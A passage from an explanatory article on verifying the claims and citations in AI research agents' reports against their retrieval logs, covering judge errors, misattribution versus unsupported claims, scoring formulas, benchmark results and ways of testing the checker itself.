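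Human and model verdicts agreed much more closely when used to rank whole systems, with a Kendall's τ above 0.79, where 1 means the same order. Errors on individual sentences partly cancel out when a system has hundreds of sentences. A model judge can therefore be good enough to compare research agents but too unreliable to settle one disputed claim in a report. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the human mistakes would still limit how well anyone could measure the improvement.

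### Numbers, dates, negation and lost doubt

Small changes in wording cause many of the difficult cases. The passages about Easton Quay in this table are invented.

| Passage | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Buses carried 1.31 million passengers, against 1.06 million the year before." | Passenger numbers rose by nearly a quarter. | Supported |
| The same passage | Passenger numbers rose by 1.31 million. | Contradicted |
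| "The council paid £2.1 million for the scheme in 2023–24." | The council paid £2.1 million for the scheme between January and December 2023. | Not supported |
| "The survey found no evidence that free travel had reduced car traffic." | Free travel did not reduce car traffic. | Not supported |
| "Free travel may have brought more shoppers into town." | Free travel brought more shoppers into town. | Not supported |

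A rule that just compares numbers would get the first two rows wrong. The supported claim contains no number from the passage, and the contradicted one contains a matching number with the wrong meaning. Hobbs and Hinson used such a rule, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching only 29 unsupported ones. A mismatch is still a good reason to recheck a claim, but it isn't enough to reject one.

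Small judges are also poor at arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into claims, half of them with a wrong answer. MiniCheck-7B judged 51.3% of the claims correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2%. Extra training on similar problems raised ThinknCheck's score only to 61.0%. The judge should therefore identify the figures and what they measure, and leave the calculation to an ordinary program. The program also needs a rule for rounding. The rise in passenger numbers is 23.6%, so the rule should accept "nearly a quarter" and "about 24%" but reject "23%".

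Checking a date often requires information outside the passage. If a newspaper article says that buses became free "last year", the judge needs the publication date to check a claim about 2023. The date the agent fetched the page is a poor substitute, because the article may have been online for years. In the third row of the table, the financial year covers only part of 2023, so the passage does not show how much the council paid in that calendar year.

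Negation is difficult because a claim and a passage can share nearly every word and still have opposite meanings. Negation and time together accounted for about a third of ThinknCheck's errors on SciFact. The survey in the table is also difficult to judge because it neither supports the claim that free travel reduced traffic nor shows that free travel had no effect. It may have been too small to detect a change.

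The shopper claim turns a possibility into a fact. A judge that looks mainly for shared subjects and words will probably pass it. DeepHalluBench leaves out report statements that contain words such as "may", but this does not help when the agent has removed "may" from something it read. The judge has to compare the strength of the claim with that of the passage. Turning a fact into a possibility is usually harmless, because a passage that states a fact also supports a more cautious version of it. Comparing a broad conclusion with a body of evidence is harder than comparing two sentences.

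Clear instructions can draw the judge's attention to these differences. Do Rosario and Atef told both of their judges to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated, too broad or wrong about a number or time. They later noticed that only Jev's instructions mentioned wrong names, so they added this to GPT-6 Astra's and reran its tests. Anyone comparing two judges should first check that their instructions list the same errors, because a longer list gives a judge an unfair advantage.

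Even a careful judge can't detect errors introduced when a page is summarised before it is judged. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen and colleagues save money by having a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, shorten each cited page to about 20% of its length before another model judges the claims against the summary. The summarising model sees the claims and is told to keep anything that could support or contradict them, but it may still leave out a table or a condition, which makes a supported claim look unsupported. If it shortens "may have brought more shoppers" to "brought more shoppers", an unsupported claim passes.

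Judging claims against the original passages avoids both errors. If the checker can't do this for every claim, it should at least return to the page for the claims that fail and the important ones that pass.

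## Sorting the failed claims and scoring the report

If the page a claim cites doesn't support it, something else the agent read still might. Searching the whole log for each failed claim separates those that need a different citation from those with no source in the log. Several scores can then be calculated from the counts, and they may differ widely for the same report.

### The two rounds

In DeepHalluBench, Zhan and colleagues sort claims in two rounds. In the first, the checker compares each claim in the report with the pages it cites, and each claim in the agent's notes and summaries with everything the agent retrieved. In the second, it checks the cited claims that failed against all the retrieved pages. A failed claim is misattributed if any of those pages supports it. Zhan and colleagues call the rest fabrications.

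Someone checking a single report can leave out the notes and work as follows:

1. Judge each cited claim against its cited pages. If they support the claim, its check ends here.
2. Search the whole log for the cited claims that failed and for the claims without a citation.
3. Label a cited claim "misattributed" if only the second search found support for it. Label any claim "no support in the log" if nothing supports it.

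An uncited claim that passes the second step matches what the agent read, but a reader of the report has no page to consult.

The checker should keep the first verdict after the second search. Suppose the report on Easton Quay had given the cost of the free bus scheme as £2.1 million and cited the council's final accounts, where the figure is £2.6 million. The claim fails the first round, but the operator's annual report supports it in the second, so the checker labels it misattributed. Someone who then only swapped the citation would hide that the agent had read two different figures.

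*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, gives every claim two verdicts. The citation verdict depends only on the pages the report cites, while the fact verdict can use all the evidence. For the bus scheme, a reviewer who saw a citation verdict of "contradicted" would know to look at both figures. The citation verdict can also be "not cited" or "insufficient material", and the judge's instructions state that failing to obtain a page does not count as a contradiction.

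The sorting also depends on whether several pages can support a claim together. Under DeepHalluBench's one-document rule, the figure of £8.40 per extra passenger would probably fail both rounds and count as a fabrication, even if the report cited both pages behind it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a model copies the relevant wording from each document, and a separate check judges all the copied text together. If the joint verdict differs from the model's own verdicts, the model tries again. Judging the text together is a better rule for calculations and comparisons.

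Some claims have no supporting page because the agent inferred them from other claims. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training a model for deep research and other tasks, adds a step that checks whether a claim without its own evidence follows logically from something the response has already established. For example, if the report gives bus passenger numbers of 1.31 million for the first free year and 1.06 million for the year before, it doesn't need to cite another page for the claim that numbers rose. A report checker could run this step after the second round, provided it reasons only from claims that a page supports and labels the result as an inference.

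### Where the missing support turns up

"Misattributed" covers two situations that look different to a reader. The right page may appear elsewhere in the report's citations, or the report may never mention it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, separated these when they studied chatbot answers that used web search. They had conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and they also sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies. For each claim, they looked for support in three places, in the order shown here. The last row gives the claims for which they found none:

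| Where the support was | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The citation immediately after the claim | 30% to 46% |
| Another citation in the same answer | Varied by system |
| A search result that the answer never cited | 14% to 53% (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) |
| Nowhere in the search results or citations | 15% to 20% or more |

A claim in the second row needs its citation moved. A claim in the third row needs a citation that the answer doesn't contain, so a reader can't find the page from the answer alone.

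Amani and colleagues also rated how factual the claims were. For ChatGPT, claims supported by the citation next to them scored 3.47, those supported by another citation 3.35, and those supported only by an uncited search result 3.33. Claims with no support scored 2.84, and they scored lowest on the other platforms too. So a claim whose support is in the wrong place is about as likely to be right as a correctly cited one, while a claim with no support deserves more suspicion. This is the best available reason to separate the two kinds of failure, although language models gave the ratings.

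### A report with 40 claims

Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 claims and gives citations for 34 of them. The cited pages support 28 of the 34. The second round therefore covers 12 claims, six that failed and six without a citation. The log supports two of the failed claims and four of the uncited ones.

| | Cited claims | Uncited claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | 28 | – | 28 |
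| Only another page in the log supports it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| No page in the log supports it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that their own citations support:

$\dfrac{28}{34} \approx 82\%$

Readers can use this figure to see how often following a citation will confirm the claim. It excludes uncited claims, so deleting weak citations raises it. Removing the citations from the four unsupported cited claims would make it 28 out of 30, or 93%.

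Support anywhere in the log is the share of all claims that match something the agent read:

$\dfrac{28 + 2 + 4}{40} = 85\%$

This figure is for someone assessing the agent's research, because it measures how much of the report could have come from the retrieved pages. Citation mistakes don't affect it.

The combined failure rate counts misattributed claims together with those that have no support:

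$\dfrac{2 + 6}{40} = 20\%$

This follows Zhan and colleagues' formula and is the most useful of the three for planning corrections. Two claims need a different citation, and six need a new source or must be removed. The 85% and the 20% add up to more than 100% because both include the two misattributed claims, which the log supports but which have the wrong citations.

The combined failure rate counts the four supported but uncited claims as successes. If the publisher requires a working citation for every claim, only 28 of the 40 claims (70%) meet the standard, and 12 need attention. All four percentages describe the same report correctly, so a published score should always include its numerator and denominator.

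### What counts as one item

Some benchmarks count pairs of claims and sources. Fan and colleagues, for example, judge a claim separately against each source it cites. Suppose six of the 28 well-supported claims each cite a second page that adds nothing. Now 28 of 40 pairs show support, so the rate falls to 70%, even though every claim that passed before still has a page that confirms it. Counting pairs helps find padded citations, but the result isn't comparable with the share of claims that are supported.

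The number of cited claims also depends on how citations are assigned. When a claim has no citation, Han and colleagues check the earlier text for one before deciding that the claim has no source. If two of the six uncited claims inherited a citation this way and the page supported both, citation accuracy would become 30 out of 36, or 83%. The change is small here, but it could be large in a report that cites each page once per paragraph.

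Missing page text also affects the score. Suppose the checker had no text for the pages cited by two of the six failed claims. Counting those claims as failures gives 28 out of 34, but if both pages support their claims, the score is 30 out of 34. The score is best reported as "between 82% and 88%, with two claims unchecked".

### How DeepHalluBench chose its questions

DeepHalluBench applies the two-round sorting to six research agents, using 100 questions chosen because they provoke errors. Zhan and colleagues started with 322 questions from three existing collections: 130 from Mind2Web2, 100 from the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, and 92 from BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions with short answers. They ran two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, on all of them and kept the 25 questions from each collection with the highest average error score.

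That score weighted four groups of errors equally: misattributed or unsupported claims, neglect of relevant evidence, failure to follow the user's request, and later steps built on earlier errors. Some questions may therefore have entered the set mainly because agents ignored part of the request. The final set also kept three quarters of the candidate questions on geography and the environment, but far smaller shares of those on science and technology or lifestyle.

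The remaining 25 questions have no answer. The researchers took solvable questions and changed a detail, such as a date or a person's attribute, so that no answer fitted all the conditions. They then spent about 30 minutes on each one to confirm that the evidence did not lead to an answer. An agent should report that it found no answer to these questions.

Half of the final set requires a report or another long answer, and the other half requires a short one. The benchmark tests agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen), xAI (Grok) and Salesforce. Only the Salesforce agent is open source.

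### What the six agents got wrong

The table gives the results from the latest version of the paper. The first version used different error categories, so its figures should not be mixed with these.

| Agent | No support in the log | Misattributed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
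| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

The Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI agents have almost identical combined rates, but their errors need different fixes. About a third of the OpenAI agent's failed claims are misattributed, compared with half of Gemini's and 56% of Perplexity's. An editor could repair most of Perplexity's failures using pages already in the log, while most of the OpenAI agent's would need new research or deletion.

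The Salesforce agent is a more extreme case. It has the worst combined rate but the second-smallest share of claims without support, after Perplexity. If every agent's citations were corrected, Salesforce would move from last place to second. Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent that reports cautiously may still cite badly.

Small differences in the table mean little because the judge's error rate is several times larger than the gap between Gemini and OpenAI. The judge was also told to accept doubtful claims, which probably lowers all the figures. The difference between 7.5% and 21.4% for misattribution is large enough to take more seriously.

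Even there, the denominator complicates the comparison. Zhan and colleagues divide by all the claims they extract from a run, including those in the agent's notes and summaries as well as the final report. Suppose the log behind the 40-claim report also contains 60 claims in the agent's notes, and six of these have no support. Adding them changes the results as follows:

| | Report only | Report and notes |
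|---|---|---|
| No support in the log | 6/40 = 15% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Misattributed | 2/40 = 5% | 2/100 = 2% |
| Combined | 8/40 = 20% | 14/100 = 14% |

The misattribution rate drops most because only a claim with a citation can be misattributed, and the notes in this example have none. Commercial agents also differ in how much of their work they show. An agent that shows many notes could look better at citation than one that shows few, even if their reports were equally good. So the benchmark's 7.5% misattribution rate for OpenAI does not mean that 7.5% of the claims in its reports are misattributed.

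Mixing short answers with reports affects the figures too. Unsupported claims were more common when a question demanded a short, exact answer. Misattribution was more common in the open-ended half, which Zhan and colleagues explain by the many citations in long reports. Someone who uses these agents only for reports might therefore see fewer unsupported claims and more wrong citations than the table shows.

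A low failure rate also doesn't mean that the agent answered the question. On the 50 questions that had either a short answer or no answer, the Salesforce agent had the highest accuracy, 40%, because it reported "no answer" most of the time. It was right on 80% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. OpenAI's agent was right on 28% of each kind. Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either run succeeded, so these figures overstate how often a single run succeeds.

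### How often this happens in ordinary use

The DeepHalluBench rates are not estimates for everyday questions. The researchers kept the questions that caused the most errors and added 25 that nobody could answer, which should raise the rates. The lenient judge and the notes in the denominator may lower them. There is no reliable way to correct for all of these effects. Zhan and colleagues cite 2025 releases for all six agents, and newer versions may perform differently.

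The donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied are closer to normal use, because people had asked those questions for their own purposes. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in anything the chatbot had cited or retrieved. These everyday answers did no better than those in the stress test, but the two measurements differ in almost every respect. A chatbot can answer partly from general knowledge, and its user may not expect a source for every remark. The researchers also scraped the web pages apparently after the conversations, so some of the evidence may have changed or disappeared. For privacy reasons, they used a separate judge model for each platform, which makes the platforms hard to compare.

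These were chat answers, usually with a few citations each. A good estimate for research reports would need a random sample of real requests, complete logs and the same judge for every agent.

### Rates, counts and single scores

An accuracy rate also doesn't show how many errors a report contains, and that number matters more to someone who has to correct the report. *MiroEval* checked every claim in 70 reports per system against the web. Qwen's agent and MiniMax's had similar average accuracy, 73.1% and 71.8%. But MiniMax's reports contained more than twice as many claims, and 486 of them were wrong, compared with 244 for Qwen. That is about seven wrong claims per report for MiniMax and three or four for Qwen.

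An agent can also cite accurately and still do poor research. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that runs on a user's own device. In one set-up, sources supported 58% of the cited claims, close to the best result in the study, but recall was only 40%, a sign that the agent was confidently citing the wrong papers. The paper therefore always reports citation support alongside recall and a third measure, trustworthy coverage, which stayed between 22% and 33%.

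Training is one use that does require a single number, because the training software needs a reward for each report. *Thomson* gives each type of outcome a weight and takes the average over all claims:

$S = \dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(o_i)$

Here N is the number of claims, oᵢ is the outcome for claim i, and w is the weight for that outcome. With invented weights of 1 for a sound claim, 0.5 for a misattributed one and 0 for an unsupported one, the 40-claim report scores (32 + 1) / 40, or 0.825. A report with 30 sound claims, six misattributed and four unsupported gets the same score. The weights determine how many misattributed claims count as badly as one unsupported claim, and no choice of weights is obviously correct. The separate counts are better for diagnosing an agent.

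Many benchmarks score reports with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as coverage, insight and clarity. A rubric score can stay high while individual claims fail. If the report on Easton Quay gave the cost as £3.1 million instead of £2.1 million, it would still address the cost and be just as clear. A judge with only the report and the rubric would probably give it the same score.

*MiroEval* shows how much a report's quality score can differ from the score for its claims. A language model wrote a rubric for each task and used it to rate the report's quality, while a different process checked the claims.

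| System | Rubric score | Rank of 13 | Claims found right | Rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.7 | 2 | 65.4% | 11 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 55.4 | 13 | 72.6% | 6 |

Kimi's reports scored very well for insight, but the checker found 595 wrong claims in them and couldn't verify another 1,256. Manus scored lowest for insight but had only 191 wrong claims, partly because it made fewer than half as many claims as Kimi. The checker used the open web, so these figures measure whether claims were true, not whether the log supported them. Still, they are good evidence that scoring a report with a rubric cannot replace checking its individual claims.

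### Comparing the main findings with the process

*MiroEval* also compares the report with the recorded research, but more coarsely than the two-round sorting does. A model breaks the record of a run into steps, such as searching, inspecting evidence and revising a plan, and extracts the run's main findings. It then compares these with the report's main findings in two directions.

The first comparison checks whether the important findings from the process reached the report. If the agent had established that passenger numbers on Easton Quay's evening buses rose by 40%, but the report left this out, the score would fall. Sorting the report's claims can't detect such an omission, because the missing finding isn't one of them.

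The second comparison starts from the report and checks whether the research process supports its conclusions well enough. If the report concluded that free buses had revived the town centre, but nothing in the recorded research led to that conclusion, this score would fall. This is the traceability score, on which systems did much worse than on factual accuracy.

| System (text-only tasks) | From process to report | From report to process | Gap |
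|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 23.7 |
| OpenAI | 83.6 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 33.9 |
| Grok | 74.6 | 42.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 72.9 | 50.6 | 22.3 |
| Doubao | 65.7 | 36.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 59.6 | 39.7 | 19.9 |

All 13 systems scored 20 to 34 points higher from process to report than from report to process. They generally put what they found into the report, then added conclusions that the recorded research did not account for. The scores don't show whether these additions were inventions, reasonable inferences or results of steps that the system didn't log.

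The size of the scores also depends heavily on the judge model. When MiroMind replaced its GPT judge with Gemini, the overall scores for text-only tasks rose by 13 to 17 points, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves. Five experts who ranked ten of the systems on a small sample of tasks also agreed with the benchmark on the top three. MiroMind's own MiroThinker-H1 came first, so an independent replication would be useful.

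The overall process score, which combines these comparisons with ratings of the research itself, correlated at 0.88 with the combined score for report quality and factual accuracy. This result is only suggestive because it covers just 13 systems, three of them from the same family. The scores are also averages over many tasks, so a good process score is weak evidence about any particular claim.

The comparison is also limited as a log check because the main findings of the process include the agent's own intermediate conclusions. The judge might accept an unsourced note such as "traffic down 6%" as the origin of the same statement in the report. The two-round sorting would reject that claim.

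The two methods work well together. Comparing the main findings takes far fewer judgements than sorting the claims, and it can reveal omissions and unsupported conclusions. Sorting the claims then identifies which sentences need a new citation and which have no support.

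## Testing the checker before relying on it

Suppose an agent's report contains 300 claims, and 30 of them have no support in the log. The checker gives the right verdict on 90% of the supported claims and 90% of the unsupported ones.

| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| Checker passes the claim | 3 | 243 | 246 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

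The checker catches nearly all the unsupported claims, but half of its flags are wrong. Its passes are much more reliable, since only 3 of the 246 claims it accepts lack support. Counting every flagged claim as unsupported would give a failure rate of 18% (54 out of 300), when the true rate is 10%.

Let b be the share of claims without support (the base rate), c the share of those that the checker catches, and a the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

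$\dfrac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,a}$

Flags are less reliable when a report has fewer unsupported claims. If only 5% of the claims lacked support, about a third of the flags would be right. Reducing false alarms improves reliability more than catching more errors does. In the 300-claim report, lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would make 83% of the flags right, while catching every unsupported claim would raise the share only to 53%.

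Someone who knows a and c can also correct a measured failure rate m:

$b = \dfrac{m - a}{c - a} = \dfrac{0.18 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.10$

The hard part is estimating a and c for the kind of report at hand. Four tests can help.

### Standard fact-checking sets

The easiest way to test a checker is to run it on claims that people have already labelled. The checker that Zhan and colleagues built for DeepHalluBench scored 95.2% on FEVER but 87.3% on SciFact-Open. Its accuracy differed by about eight points between two carefully prepared datasets, so it could easily change again on an agent's log, where the claims come from a language model's prose and the evidence is whatever the agent fetched.

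Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found evidence that these scores can transfer poorly in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They ran five checkers on the same cited answers, which language models had written from scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% across the checkers. The strictest checker, an entailment model, had accepted only 25% of the supported claims in SciFact, a related dataset. If it had rejected supported claims at the same rate in the models' answers, it would have flagged most of their citations, but it flagged fewer than one in five. Correcting its results with the SciFact error rate would therefore give a meaningless estimate.

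The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences and found that when one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

Some of the labels in standard test sets are wrong too. Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact's checker on 188 SciFact claims, and it disagreed with the label on 29. In 12 of these cases, the abstract supplied as evidence did not justify the label. One claim, labelled supported, was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants, but it described a rare mutation that might roughly double the risk.

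Huang and colleagues estimate that with better labels their checker's accuracy would rise from 84.6% to 94.7%. This is probably too high. They count all 12 of those cases in the checker's favour and extrapolate from only ten of the other disagreements. They also reviewed only disagreements, so any claim that both the checker and the label got wrong still counts as correct.

A standard set is still useful for finding a broken prompt or a badly chosen threshold, but it can't supply the error rates for a particular agent's reports.

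### Auditing whole logs

People can instead go through complete logs and compare each step of the checker's work with their own judgement. Zhan and colleagues did this in an audit of 20 logs, containing about 8,800 units, and also tested how accurately the logs had been rebuilt. Two annotators with fact-checking experience independently checked whether the claims were split properly, whether the verdicts on the agent's actions were right and whether later errors depended on earlier ones.

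The annotators' agreement had a Cohen's κ of 0.83. This measure compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Two people who each approve 90% of the units at random will agree on 82% of them. At the same approval rates, a κ of 0.83 requires agreement on about 97%. So the two annotators applied the rules consistently, but κ does not measure whether the checker was right.

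After each round, the annotators resolved their disagreements and the researchers used the results to improve the checker's prompts. The share of units with discrepancies fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%, but all three rounds used the same 20 logs. The prompts may have improved in general, or only for the pages, topics and phrasing in those logs. The 4% shows that the researchers could fix the known problems, but the error rate on new logs is probably higher.

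The final rating is also hard to reconcile with the 4%. A log rated "clean" could have at most five minor discrepancies, but 4% of the units in an average log is about 18.

It would be better to refine the prompts on ten logs and keep the other ten for a single final test. If that test leads to more changes, the next test needs new logs.

The audit also did not check whether passages support claims, which Zhan and colleagues tested on the standard sets instead. Each pass took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per unit. That may be enough time to notice a badly split claim, but not to search hundreds of pages for evidence. An audit of support verdicts would have to cover far fewer claims and spend longer on each.

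### Auditing the flags

Checking only the flagged claims takes less work and shows directly how many flags are right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) reports an audit of every claim its checker had refuted. The study concerned question answering, not a research agent. Working from memory, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages from the guidelines.

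The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search settings, so the same claim could be flagged repeatedly. They grouped the 606 flagged instances into 160 distinct claims.

| What the audit found | Flagged instances | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| The checker was wrong | 235 | 75 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
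| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

True hallucinations made up 47% of the flagged instances but only 37% of the distinct claims flagged, because the checker tended to flag true hallucinations more often across runs and settings. An audit report should state whether it counts instances or distinct claims.

To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. A second model, GPT-5.4, had already rejudged a sample of 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The doctor reviewed all 11 of these and 89 chosen at random from the rest. Three of the disputed claims and two of the others were wrong. Disputed claims were deliberately overrepresented, so the estimate weights each group by its share of the 300:

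$\dfrac{289}{300} \times \dfrac{2}{89} + \dfrac{11}{300} \times \dfrac{3}{11} \approx 3.2\%$

If 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, the checker missed about 450 errors. It would then have caught 284 of roughly 740 errors and wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound claims. Even so, more than half of its flags were wrong, because errors were rare. These figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, or from about 100 to nearly 1,000 missed errors.

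A single run of the check caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. Using GPT-5.4 as a second judge to confirm flags had a smaller effect. It agreed with 234 of the 284 correct flags but also with 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. Keeping only the flags that both models supported would have raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 61% but lost 50 real errors.

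The count of 235 checker errors is less certain than the count of true hallucinations, because the doctor confirmed every true hallucination but did not systematically review the checker errors. Some of the 235 may have been real hallucinations. Masimov and colleagues also relied on only one doctor, so they could not measure how often another doctor would have disagreed.

Flags can be much more reliable when the checker has strict rules for contradiction. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a checker compared 77,272 claims with company filings. It could refute a claim only if it found evidence about the same company, period, measure and accounting method, and it gave claims it could not settle a separate label. It refuted 1,063 claims. Human reviewers examined 200 of these refutations and agreed with 188. If the sample is representative,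 the checker wrongly refuted fewer than one sound claim in a thousand.

A log checker could apply the same rules to its "contradicted" verdicts. The rules would help less with "no support in the log" verdicts, because a failed search looks the same as missing evidence. Luo and colleagues' results don't show how many errors the checker missed, because their audit of accepted claims still has placeholders instead of numbers.

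People reviewing a flag should first see only the passages the judge saw, then search the rest of the log. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), human reviewers kept 14 of 20 automated labels, but they could look up evidence that the checker didn't have. The six labels they changed therefore mix errors of judgement with failed searches, which need different fixes.

### Planting errors

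Errors are rare among accepted claims, so finding the missed ones by hand takes a lot of reading. A tester can avoid this by adding errors to a report and counting how many the checker finds. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *SCIENTIST CREW*, used this method on ScientistCrew, a group of 30 agents that writes a scientific paper from a project's code and results. They tested the agent that checks the paper's citations and the agent that checks its claims.

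Nguyen and Bagci took a finished paper and changed five citations to point to papers that did not support the sentences. They also widened six claims beyond the evidence. For example, they changed "not significant at 20% noise" to say that the result was significant at every noise level. They then ran the two checking agents three times.

| | Planted errors found | False alarms on unchanged items |
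|---|---|---|
| Citations | 15 of 15 | 0 of 18 |
| Claims | 18 of 18 | 2 of 57 |

The totals add up three runs on the same items, so the 33 planted errors are 11 errors counted three times. A checker that misses one error in five would still find all 11 in a single run about 9% of the time.

Natural errors were harder to find than planted ones. Two people read five finished papers and found five sentences that claimed more than the studies had tested. One said that label noise lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only logistic regression. The claim-checking agent caught three of the five but flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the readers accepted. Only 3 of its 27 flags were right, compared with 18 of 20 in the planted test. Errors were much more common in the planted test, which had six for every 19 unchanged claims.

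Nguyen and Bagci then made the agent list what each study had not tested. With this change, it caught four of the five sentences but also flagged 21 acceptable ones. They acknowledge that they wrote the new rules after reading the labels for these papers, so this result has the same weakness as the 20-log audit.

A test with planted errors also needs unchanged text, because a checker that flags every claim would catch every error. *AtomCite* (2026), which tests whether cited pages support claims in long documents, includes a checker that reads only the text extracted from page images. That checker caught over 99% of human-confirmed errors but also rejected nearly half of the supported claims.

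False alarms should be reported as counts as well as rates. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on copies of scientific papers without planted errors. On machine learning papers, a more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9. But the model's total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that was false rose from 9% to 13%.

The difficulty of the planted errors matters most when testers use them to choose a threshold. Suppose the checker gives each claim a score, with lower scores meaning less support. The method used by Goo and colleagues sorts the scores of n claims known to be unsupported, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such claims, the checker flags everything that scores no higher than the claim in position

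$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 25 unsupported claims and a target of 90%, k is 24. On average, the threshold will catch at least 90% of new unsupported claims if they resemble the original 25. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using easy examples, in which the passage came from the right paper but did not answer the question. That threshold caught only 37% of harder cases, in which people had judged a scientific claim unsupported by the evidence.

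Planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that agents actually make. Huang and colleagues based theirs on errors they had seen in real reports. They swapped the authors of two studies, changed "one per 1,000" cells to one in 300, and turned one of several factors into "the primary factor". For the report on Easton Quay's free buses, a tester could make these changes:

| Planted change | What it tests |
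|---|---|
| Cite the newspaper article for the passenger numbers | Whether the checker notices a wrong citation |
| Change the rise in passengers from 24% to 42% | Whether it compares the figures |
| Change "may have brought more shoppers into town" to "brought more shoppers into town" | Whether it notices that the report is more certain than the page |
| Delete the operator's annual report from a copy of the log and leave the cost claim unchanged | Whether it passes a claim that has lost its evidence |

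For each change, a person should confirm that nothing else in the log supports the altered claim. If something does, a checker that correctly accepts the claim will be scored as missing an error.

### When the experts are wrong

All four tests depend on someone knowing the right answer. Huang and colleagues found that experts missed many errors in research reports. The experts were PhD students who had published in the relevant field. To make the subject as familiar as possible, each student wrote six research questions and chose three of the resulting reports. About a quarter of the claims they judged were hidden test items with known answers. The students knew that such tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% right.

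The experts' 60.8% score mostly measures how well they spotted planted errors, which made up 120 of the 143 test claims. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. On ordinary reports, where most claims are sound, the experts might score higher. Their task was also harder than checking claims against a log because they had to search the scientific literature for evidence.

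Huang and colleagues then let a checker challenge the experts' labels. Where it disagreed, it had to give its evidence and reasons, and the expert changed the label only if the checker's case was stronger. The experts knew that both they and the checker could be wrong. After this first round of disputes, the results for the 143 test claims were as follows:

| Expert at first | Checker | Expert afterwards | Claims |
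|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and resisted 19 of the 23 mistaken challenges, which raised their accuracy to 80.4%. Two more rounds with stronger checkers raised it to about 86% and then 90.9%. The later rounds also took less time. The first of the four rounds, in which the experts worked alone, took about two thirds of their time.

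Some of the gain may have come simply from rereading the claims, and Huang and colleagues report no comparison group that did this without a checker's arguments. But much of the gain probably came from the evidence, since the experts rejected most of the bad arguments.

The results suggest that human reviewers, even specialists, mislabel some claims. Anyone testing a log checker should ask reviewers to point to the passage behind each label, and hide some claims with known answers among those they review. When the checker and a reviewer disagree, someone should recheck the evidence before counting the checker's verdict as an error.

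But disputes can't correct mistakes that both sides share. The first round didn't improve the labels of any of the 16 claims that both the expert and the checker had misjudged. Disputes can also make labels agree more with the checkers without making the labels more accurate. If a checker and its successors tend to accept the same kind of weak evidence, their arguments may gradually persuade reviewers to accept it too.

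To guard against this, Huang and colleagues keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims, and experts recheck the labels once updates have changed more than 5% of them. These safeguards matter because the plan is for AI agents to settle most future disputes. When a human and an agent had to agree on every change, accuracy was slightly higher in one round and slightly lower in the next. The hidden claims are mostly planted errors, so they may not reveal drift on subtler questions, such as how much evidence a broad conclusion needs.

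### How DeepFact's own checker compares

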